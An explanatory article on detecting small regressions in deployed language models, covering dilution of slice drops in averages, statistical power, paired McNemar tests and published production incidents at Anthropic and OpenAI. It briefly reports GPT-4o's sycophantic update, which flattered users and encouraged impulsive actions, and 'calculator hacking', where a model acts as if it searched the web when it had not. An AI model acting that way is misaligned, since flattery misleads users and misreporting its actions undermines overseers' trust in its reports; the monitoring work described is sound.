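# Finding small regressions in unknown parts of a deployed model's behaviour

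## How a regression in one group of prompts disappears in the average

A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes responses to prompts. A deployed model answers live requests from people or other software. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) treat the model, its input data, the servers that run it and the applications that use its output as one system in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. A change to any of these parts can change the responses, and the people who rely on the model may not hear of it. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) noted in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that OpenAI had already updated its gpt-3.5-turbo model twice without making the updates visible to developers who used it.

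A regression is a fall in the quality of a model's responses compared with an earlier version or period. Software operators usually monitor error rates, response times and availability, but these help little here because a model can return worse answers just as quickly as good ones. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that a system can pass all three checks while being systematically wrong for one group of users. Operators therefore need to score the quality of the responses, most simply as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An aggregate metric is the average of these scores over all requests or a whole test set.

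Regressions seldom affect all prompts equally. Ma and his co-authors compared five OpenAI models at labelling online discussions as toxic or non-toxic. In a set of 174 GitHub discussions, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong after an update. The toxic discussions are an example of a slice, which is a subset of prompts or requests that share a property, such as topic, language, length or the server that handled them. The share of a slice is the fraction of all requests that fall in it, which *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) calls support. The drop is the fall in success rate within the slice, in percentage points.

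Ma and colleagues argue that regressions should be tested for at the level of slices. Single answers change too often to serve as tests (10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong across the updates they studied), and the average over the whole set is too coarse.

### Standard error, false alarms and power

A success rate measured on a finite number of requests varies by chance, even if the model stays exactly the same. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For n independent requests with a true success rate p, it is

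√( p(1 − p) / n ).

At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 requests and just under 0.1 with 100,000. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every evaluation score. The difference between the success rates of two separate periods contains the noise of both, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 1.4 times either one when the two are equal.

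Someone who sees a fall has to judge whether chance could have produced it. The p-value is the probability of a fall at least as large as the observed one if the model has not changed. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, which happens when the fall exceeds about 1.64 standard errors. If the model has not changed, this rule still raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons.

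Power is the probability that a test detects a real regression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a fixed alarm threshold and a large sample, power depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true fall divided by its standard error. A ratio of 1.64 gives a power of 50%, and a ratio of 2.5 gives 80%. When the ratio is near zero, power is barely higher than the false-alarm rate.

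These formulas assume that requests are independent, but real data often violate this assumption. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that its correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Live traffic can have the same problem, for instance when one customer's software sends thousands of near-identical requests. The calculations that follow assume independence, so they are optimistic to the extent that requests are correlated.

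### How the average dilutes a drop

Suppose that a slice with share s suffers a drop d and that nothing else changes. The average over all requests is s times the success rate in the slice plus (1 − s) times the success rate elsewhere, so it falls by

s × d.

A regression in one group of prompts moves the average by a small fraction of the drop in that group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, or it could be a 20-point drop among a tenth of the patients.

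Companies that run A/B tests, which randomly split users between two versions of a product, met this problem well before language models. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe search features at Microsoft that touch less than 0.1% of traffic. The remaining traffic adds noise but no signal to the comparison, so teams whose feature reached less than 20% of traffic also had to analyse the affected part separately. Deng and Hu warn that the simple formula, s × d, can fail for metrics that first average within each user and then across users. In their two-user example, it gives a saving of 18 milliseconds when the true saving is 26. From here on, "average" means an average over requests, for which s × d is exact.

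The loss of signal has a simple size. Let each period contain N requests, of which sN fall in the slice, and write v for p(1 − p). The signal-to-noise ratio is then

- in the slice: d / √(2v / sN) = d × √(sN / 2v)
- in the average: s × d / √(2v / N) = s × d × √(N / 2v)

If a slice makes up a fraction s of the traffic, the average's signal-to-noise ratio is √s times the slice's. Both ratios grow with the square root of the traffic, so the average needs about 1/s times as much traffic to match the slice's ratio.

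Medical statisticians reached the same result for drugs that help only patients with a certain biomarker. Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, report a calculation by Simon and Maitournam. If a fraction k of patients can benefit, a trial that enrols everyone needs about 1/k² times as many participants as a trial that enrols only those patients. However, researchers must screen N/k people to enrol N who can benefit, so the saving in people screened is only a factor of 1/k. The same distinction applies to language models, where requests are often plentiful and scoring the responses is expensive. If the affected slice is known, testing it alone saves a factor of 1/s in traffic and 1/s² in scored responses.

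Improvements on other prompts can cancel out even the small drop that remains after dilution. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark prompts, running each prompt 50 times on each model. They counted a prompt as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 8.3% of the prompts in an instruction-following test got reliably worse, but 11.3% got reliably better, so the average score rose by 1.9 points.

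### The running example

Suppose an operator scores 100,000 requests before a change and another 100,000 after it. Each set contains 100 requests from each of the same 1,000 slices. Before the change, every slice has a 90% success rate. Afterwards, one slice falls to 70% and the other 999 stay at 90%.

The share of the affected slice is 0.1%, so the average falls by 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 points, from 90% to 89.98%.

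| | All requests | Affected slice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in each window | 100,000 | 100 |
| True fall | 0.02 points | 20 points |
| Standard error of the difference if nothing has changed | about 0.13 points | about 4.2 points |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.15 | 4.7 |
| Power of a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate | about 7% | about 99% |

A test on the average detects the regression about 7% of the time, against the 5% at which it raises alarms when nothing is wrong. In more than two cases out of five the measured average is actually higher after the change than before it. The slice, tested on its own, gives the regression away almost every time. (A success rate of 70% is noisier than one of 90%, which raises the standard error in the affected slice from 4.2 to about 5.5 points. The power in the table allows for this.)

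More traffic makes the fall in the average easier to detect, but only slowly. The average would need 100 million requests in each window, a thousand times the example's traffic, to match the slice's signal-to-noise ratio. Detecting the fall with 80% power would still take about 28 million. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B from some 20,000 test questions, but that fall was about fifteen times as large as the one in the running example's average. They also used a more sensitive method, which compares the two versions question by question.

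Standard test sets are smaller still. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, about 1,000 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power. A random sample of that many prompts from the service's traffic would contain, on average, one from the affected group.

### Why looking at every slice is not enough

One remedy is to compute the success rate for each slice and look for drops. This works in the running example because the list of slices is given and the drop is large.

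Real traffic doesn't come with a list of the groups to check. An operator can sort requests by language or server if the logs record them, but the regression may be in requests that mix two languages or ask for a table inside a letter, which the logs don't mark. Ma and colleagues could trace regressions to discussions where politics had triggered the toxicity only because the dataset's creators had labelled the triggers. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) documents the same problem in medicine, where large groups of cases dominate the overall measures and unlabelled subsets can differ in performance by as much as 20% on clinically important cases. Listing every possible group is impractical, because just twenty yes-or-no properties define more than a million combinations.

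Testing many slices also produces chance findings. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 tests yield about 50 false alarms alongside the one true alarm. Corrections for multiple tests remove most of the false alarms but make real regressions harder to detect. The largest fall among the 999 unaffected slices will typically be around 14 points, so a 20-point drop stands out, but around ten of those slices would show a fall of 10 points or more. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) add in *Measurement Under Selection* that the largest observed difference tends to overstate the real one, because the same data are used to pick the pattern and to measure it.

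Each slice also contains little data. At 100 requests per window, a single test detects a 5-point drop only about one time in three. At 10 requests, the standard error of the difference is 13 points, and even a 20-point drop is hard to tell from noise. Small groups are common in practice. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a dataset in which 8 of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity had fewer than 10 observations. Analysts tend to leave such groups out or merge them into a category like "other", where a regression in one group is again averaged with the results of the rest.

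Repantis and colleagues simulated small audits, of 115 to 160 examples, in which one property raised the error rate. They then applied their own procedure, which screens candidate properties on half of the data and checks them on the rest. When the property raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, the procedure confirmed the effect in fewer than 10% of runs. The increase had to reach 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, to be confirmed in 80% of runs.

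Merging slices provides more data but dilutes the drop. If the operator in the running example merged the affected slice with nine healthy ones, the group would have 1,000 requests in each window, but the drop would shrink to 2 points, with a standard error of 1.3, and the power of a single test would fall below one half. The slice width that best balances this tradeoff depends on a regression that nobody has seen yet. Singh and colleagues ask a domain expert to set in advance the smallest group and the smallest decline worth an alarm, partly because people who receive many trivial alarms stop responding to them.

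### Unknown slices and unmeasured qualities

An unknown slice is a different problem from an unmeasured quality. In the running example, every bad response already has a score of 0, and only the grouping that would bring them together is missing. A search over possible groupings can in principle find the right one.

If a score doesn't measure the quality that fell, more traffic and better statistics won't reveal the regression. Xu and Wu scored the same instruction-following responses under a strict rule and a loose one that tolerates differences in surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. An operator who kept only the loose scores would have seen almost no trace of the change, however finely they divided the prompts, but a customer whose software needs the exact format would have noticed it at once. Naveed and colleagues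 mention a similar case, in which a recommendation model's accuracy in offline tests stays stable while its users become less satisfied.

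## Production incidents that standard evaluations missed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts of two episodes in which answers got worse for some users while its own evaluations looked normal. User complaints prompted both investigations. Each time, engineers found three separate causes, each affecting a different part of the traffic.

### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

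Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in the late summer of 2025. Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and the models run on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips.

The first incident was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a coming version with a context window of one million tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the context window is the number it can take in at once.) Short requests got worse answers on those servers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, misrouted more short requests. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. On Bedrock, it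 peaked at 0.18%.

Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. This concentrated the damage in particular conversations. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Anthropic has not published the size of the drop. If it was 20 points, as in the running example, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average score by 0.16 points. A test comparing averages over 100,000 scored requests on each side would detect that difference about one time in three. The live service would have misrouted about eight prompts from a test set of 1,000.

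The second bug came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on August 25. The servers occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

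The third bug affected the step that picks the next token. A model calculates a probability for every possible token, then draws one at random from the most likely. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method on its TPUs. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A December 2024 patch for a related fault hid the problem until late August, when engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the cause of that related fault.

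This bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3. Anthropic suspected that it also affected some Sonnet 4 requests but could not reproduce it there. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic says it normally validates changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also make spot checks and deploy first to a small "canary" group of users. The company does not list which checks each bug passed, but it gives several reasons why the process failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still succeed. The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too much. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints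 look random. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine.

Anthropic responded by building more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the production systems, where routing errors can affect the results. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known answer. Such a test could have caught the compiler fault by comparing the output of the approximate method for finding the most likely tokens with that of the existing exact method, without scoring any responses. It would have had to use one of the batch sizes that triggered the fault, and it would not have caught the routing error.

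### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second episode came from faults in the software that wraps the model in Claude Code and two related products. The model and the API were sound. The wrapping software controls which settings, instructions and parts of the conversation the model receives. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) gives the history of each change.

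On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and Anthropic decided the trade was worthwhile. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. The evaluations had detected the drop in quality but had not established how much it would matter to users.

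The March 26 change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after more than an hour away, by deleting the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had done what it did. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce; one changed how reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

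A third change, on April 16, added a length limit to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20.

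Anthropic does not report the size of that evaluation or the standard error of the result. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, so smaller tests could easily have missed the drop. Running a broader set of evaluations also makes it more likely that one score will drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models.

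### Slices defined by server, hardware and session

| Cause | What defined the slice | What exposed it | Time until the first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Short requests on servers for long contexts | User reports, then an investigation | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | Requests on misconfigured TPU servers | The same investigation | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | Model, batch size and configuration on TPUs | The same investigation; for Opus 3, matching user reports | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
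| Lower reasoning effort | Sessions on the default setting | User reports | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning | Sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | User reports, then a search for the cause | 15 days |
| Length limit | Requests with the new system prompt | Line-by-line removal with broader evaluations | 4 days |

None of these slices is a topic, so sorting prompts by topic would have scattered the misrouted requests across every group. If the running example's 1,000 slices were topics and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, each slice would contain fewer than one misrouted request on average, and its success rate would fall by 0.16 points, the same as the overall rate. Sorting by server and prompt length would put all 800 misrouted requests in one group. A 20-point drop would be easy to see there, because the success rate of a group that size has a standard error of about 1 point.

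The candidate properties in a search therefore have to include request metadata: the server, the chip, the software version, the settings and the state of the session. Some of these take work to reconstruct. For example, a log of the current request alone doesn't record whether the session has ever been idle for an hour. Finding the routing error also requires combining request length with server type, because long requests were supposed to go to long-context servers.

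OpenAI searched request metadata for the cause when users complained about its coding tool Codex in autumn 2025. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers trained models to predict hourly user retention from features of requests, including the serving cluster, hardware, software version, operating system and time of day. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, the retention analysis gave this some support, and the team took the machines out of service. Retention is a crude measure of quality because people stop using a tool for many reasons, but it requires no scoring.

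Codex also had a weakness tied to session length. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, the software has the model summarise it and start afresh from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary in a session, and a growing percentage of sessions contained them. Average quality can fall even if no slice of traffic gets worse, because a weak slice can come to make up more of the total.

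### User reports as a detector

Users test every path through a service, including those its operator forgot to evaluate. Anthropic credited detailed community reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs in the first episode, according to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025). Stickiness may also have helped, since a person who gets ten bad answers in a row is more likely to complain than ten people who get one each.

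User reports are a slow and noisy signal, though. In both episodes, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating reports in early March 2026 and made its first correction in April. Reports work best when the symptom is obvious. Codex users complained that answers switched language mid-sentence, and OpenAI traced this to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team had upgraded its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that served it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

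Users are less reliable about causes. A Claude Code user had Claude analyse 6,852 session files and linked a decline in quality to a February change that hid the model's reasoning (benvanik, 2026, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*). Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that the change affected only the display. But the user had noticed a decline in February, before the earliest of the three changes that Anthropic later listed, so Anthropic's account does not explain that part of the complaint. The user had also lost most of the January logs that would have served as a baseline.

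In another exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions all ran at high effort, so the lower default could not have caused the errors. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. Five transcripts are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest sorting turns by how much the model reasoned. Anthropic's April account does not mention the problem.

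### The GPT-4o rollback: a behaviour nobody measured

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns.

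Dividing those numbers by topic, language or server would not necessarily have helped, because sycophantic answers could score higher. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. Its A/B tests also used thumbs ratings as a metric, so a slice full of sycophantic answers might have looked like an improvement. To fix this, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

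The company detected the problem quickly once everyone had the update. After watching early use and feedback for two days, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback on Monday.

### Regressions missing from the record

Incident reports cover only regressions that somebody noticed, engineers traced and a company chose to explain. Investigations can also end too early. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch) describes a fault that shipped in Codex on October 1, 2025 and that OpenAI missed in the investigation it published at the end of that month. Codex was deleting settings that programs use to find certain software libraries. For users with particular library set-ups, calculations that Codex launched ran between 11 and 300 times slower, with no error message. Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the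 next day, 100 days after the fault shipped. This fault affected speed, but the quality of answers can also decline without an error message.

Many public notices give far less detail than these accounts. When OpenAI opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on October 27, 2026, it listed three affected API services and wrote that it was investigating a potential issue. It did not describe a symptom or identify which requests were affected. OpenAI also states on the page that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' experience may differ.

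The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often regressions happen or how large they usually are. They skew towards coding tools, whose users keep logs and share what they notice, and towards conspicuous symptoms such as Thai characters in an English reply. A 5-point drop in the quality of legal summaries in a less common language might draw no complaints. The repair times in the table have the same bias because they leave out regressions that nobody has found.

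## Scoring responses and comparing two versions prompt by prompt

An operator can score responses with any of several signals, but each misses some kinds of failure. How the operator compares the two versions' scores determines how small a drop they can detect.

### Signals available for each request

The most direct way to score a response is to check it against a reference answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but live requests rarely come with a reference answer, and the check can fail for reasons unrelated to quality. When Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on a set of hard maths problems, even the unmodified model scored close to zero because of a mismatch in how the scoring program read its answers. They dropped the set because a score near zero has little room to fall.

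For open-ended requests, operators often use a judge, a language model that scores another model's responses. A judge can apply a written rubric to any response, but operators can miss problems that the rubric doesn't cover. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined 220 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge's rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

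None of the notes counted as a failure, because the agent's automatic quality gate ignored the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers found 23 defects and the gate found none. This was due more to the gate ignoring the scores than to the judge missing defects, though the system did miss some types of defect more than others. It was weakest on errors that spanned several turns, such as when a customer said "confirm my order" and the agent had lost track of which order it had proposed.

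A program can count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) compared this method with the majority verdict of three people on 200 responses. The two agreed 80% of the time, and the program counted more refusals than the people did. A new version that only phrases its answers differently could therefore appear to refuse more often. Counting refusals also misses every case where the model answers but gets it wrong.

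User feedback is another signal of response quality. *Feedback by Design* (2026) summarises research showing that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are sparse, noisy and coarse, and that most of the usable feedback in conversations comes from short retries and terse follow-ups. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later turns of long conversations. But a retry can mean that the user wants a second draft, and users who give up leave no feedback.

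User feedback can still reveal problems that a judge overlooks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise responses with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem more often, but judges frequently preferred the versions that had not fixed it.

### Live traffic and replayed prompts

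In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same prompts, and the operator compares their scores prompt by prompt. Comparing live traffic before and after a change is unpaired, because each version answers different requests.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a release procedure that uses both paired and unpaired comparisons. The new version first answers a fixed set of prompts, divided into slices. It then receives copies of live requests, and the operator records its responses without showing them to users. In both stages, the two versions' responses can be paired by prompt. Next, the new version serves a small fraction of real traffic. Each user sees a response from only one version, so this comparison is unpaired, but only this stage produces ratings and retries for the new version.

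An operator can also replay logged conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next response. They used judges to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in production, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

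Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find what caused such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and production.

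An operator who compares replayed responses with logged ones may therefore mistake a difference in environment for a regression. Running both versions in the same environment avoids this, but can miss faults that exist only on production servers, such as Anthropic's routing error. Replaying a single turn can also miss faults that build up over a session.

Live comparisons include every production fault, but the requests change from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

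### The exact one-sided McNemar test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar described a test for comparing two proportions measured on the same subjects. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that looks only for regressions. Suppose that an old and a new version each answer the same 100 prompts:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 80 | b = 10 |
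| Old version fails | c = 2 | 8 |

The old version succeeds on 90 prompts and the new one on 82. The 88 prompts on which the versions agree add the same amount to both scores, so the fall of 8 points comes entirely from the 12 flips, the prompts whose score changed. For N prompts, the fall in the success rate is

(b − c) / N.

If the two versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. Given b + c flips, b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads:

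[ C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c) ] / 2^(b+c),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the 4,096 possible results of 12 tosses, 66 have ten heads, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. The p-value is therefore 79/4,096, or 1.9%, and the test raises an alarm at the 5% threshold. An unpaired test on the same two success rates gives about 5.2% and narrowly misses.

The test is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. It keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% even when flips are rare, but it needs at least five flips to raise an alarm. With only four flips, the p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, even if all four go the wrong way.

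### Why pairing reduces noise

In an unpaired comparison, one period may contain more hard prompts by chance, which changes the success rate even if the model stays the same. Pairing removes this source of noise because both versions answer the same prompts.

The change in score on each prompt is −1, 0 or +1. If the versions are equally good, the variance of this change equals the flip probability f, so the standard error of the difference in mean score over N prompts is √(f/N). The unpaired formula gives √(2p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate. With p = 50% and f = 10%, the paired variance is one fifth of the unpaired variance, so a paired test needs one fifth as many prompts.

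Pairing helps more when the two versions' scores are more strongly correlated across prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). This fits the standard prediction of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. If every prompt were equally hard and the models succeeded or failed independently, ρ would be zero and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed.

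Suppose the operator in the running example replays one set of 100,000 prompts on both versions, and 3% of scores flip even without a regression. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference in averages from 0.13 to 0.055 points. The power to detect the 0.02-point fall rises only from 7% to 10%, because the regression is still averaged with all the unaffected prompts. Reaching 80% power would take about 4.6 million prompts instead of 28 million. Within a slice of 100 prompts, the power of a single test rises from about 73% to 86% for a 10-point drop, and from about 34% to 40% for a 5-point drop.

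Prompts that never flip take compute to run but don't help detect a change. Removing every prompt on which the versions agree would reduce N but leave b, c and the p-value the same. To try to identify such prompts in advance, Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For 5,604 questions, the score was the same in all ten runs. The remaining questions included 89% of the flips caused by one form of compression and 86% of those caused by a harsher one.

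Removing prompts that the old version always got right suits repeated tests of similar changes. It is riskier when the type of regression is unknown, because a bug can break those prompts. For example, an operator who removed all the easy prompts in one language might miss a fault that affects only that language.

### Flips when nothing has changed

Some scores flip even when the model stays the same. One reason is deliberate randomness in choosing tokens, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but its output can still vary because of rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware, the serving software and the other requests in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely,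 this difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the response may then diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects were negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

The number format also matters. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured disturbances eight times as large in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, as in float16, which stores more digits of each number. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that bfloat16 was several times less stable across different numbers of GPUs. Training can make a model less sensitive to rounding, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports that this removed only 35% of token flips on a set of maths problems and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

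To see how often such effects change a final score, Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then reran it in four ways that in theory should not make the model worse. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of scores. Using one GPU instead of eight flipped 2.4%, changing the type of GPU flipped about 2.7%, and changing the serving software flipped about 2.8%. Scores flipped about equally often in both directions, and the tests flagged none of the four reruns. All but three of the 331 flips in the repeated run came from the benchmark of hard maths problems, so the normal flip rate can differ greatly between slices.

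### Small drops in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues also tested compressed models, which store some of their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. They used 20,282 items for the 70-billion-parameter model because they had dropped the maths set.

| Model and change | Only old succeeded (b) | Only new succeeded (c) | Fall in points | Pooled p-value | Max-drop p-value | Fisher p-value |
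|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command repeated | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, weights and activations in 8-bit format (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights only (w8a16) | 577 | 549 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

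(Weights are a model's learned numbers, activations are the intermediate results it calculates, and the cache stores results for earlier tokens.)

The second and third rows have almost the same number of flips, but only the third has a clear excess of bad ones. A limit on the number of flips would barely distinguish the two models, even though the third is worse than the original and the second shows no sign of being worse.

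Detecting the 0.29-point fall depended on pairing the scores by prompt. The paired standard error was 0.14 points. If the two runs had used separate prompts, it would have been about 0.49 points, well above the fall.

The three p-values come from different ways of combining the benchmarks:

- The pooled test adds up b and c over all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals.
- The max-drop test calculates how far b exceeds half the flips in each benchmark, measured in standard errors, and takes the largest excess. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every benchmark to find how often chance alone produces a maximum at least that large.
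- Fisher's method runs a separate McNemar test on each benchmark and computes −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values. If nothing has changed in any of T benchmarks, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test had the most power when all the benchmarks got slightly worse, and the max-drop test had the most power when only one did. Fisher's method ranked between the two.

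The w8a16 model shows how pooling can hide a localised drop. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 flips were bad and 4 were good, which has a p-value of 0.4% on its own. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, 138 were bad and 163 good. Pooling all the benchmarks nearly cancelled the GPQA drop, but the max-drop and Fisher tests both flagged the model. The max-drop test accounts for picking the worst of six benchmarks, and general corrections for multiple tests serve the same purpose.

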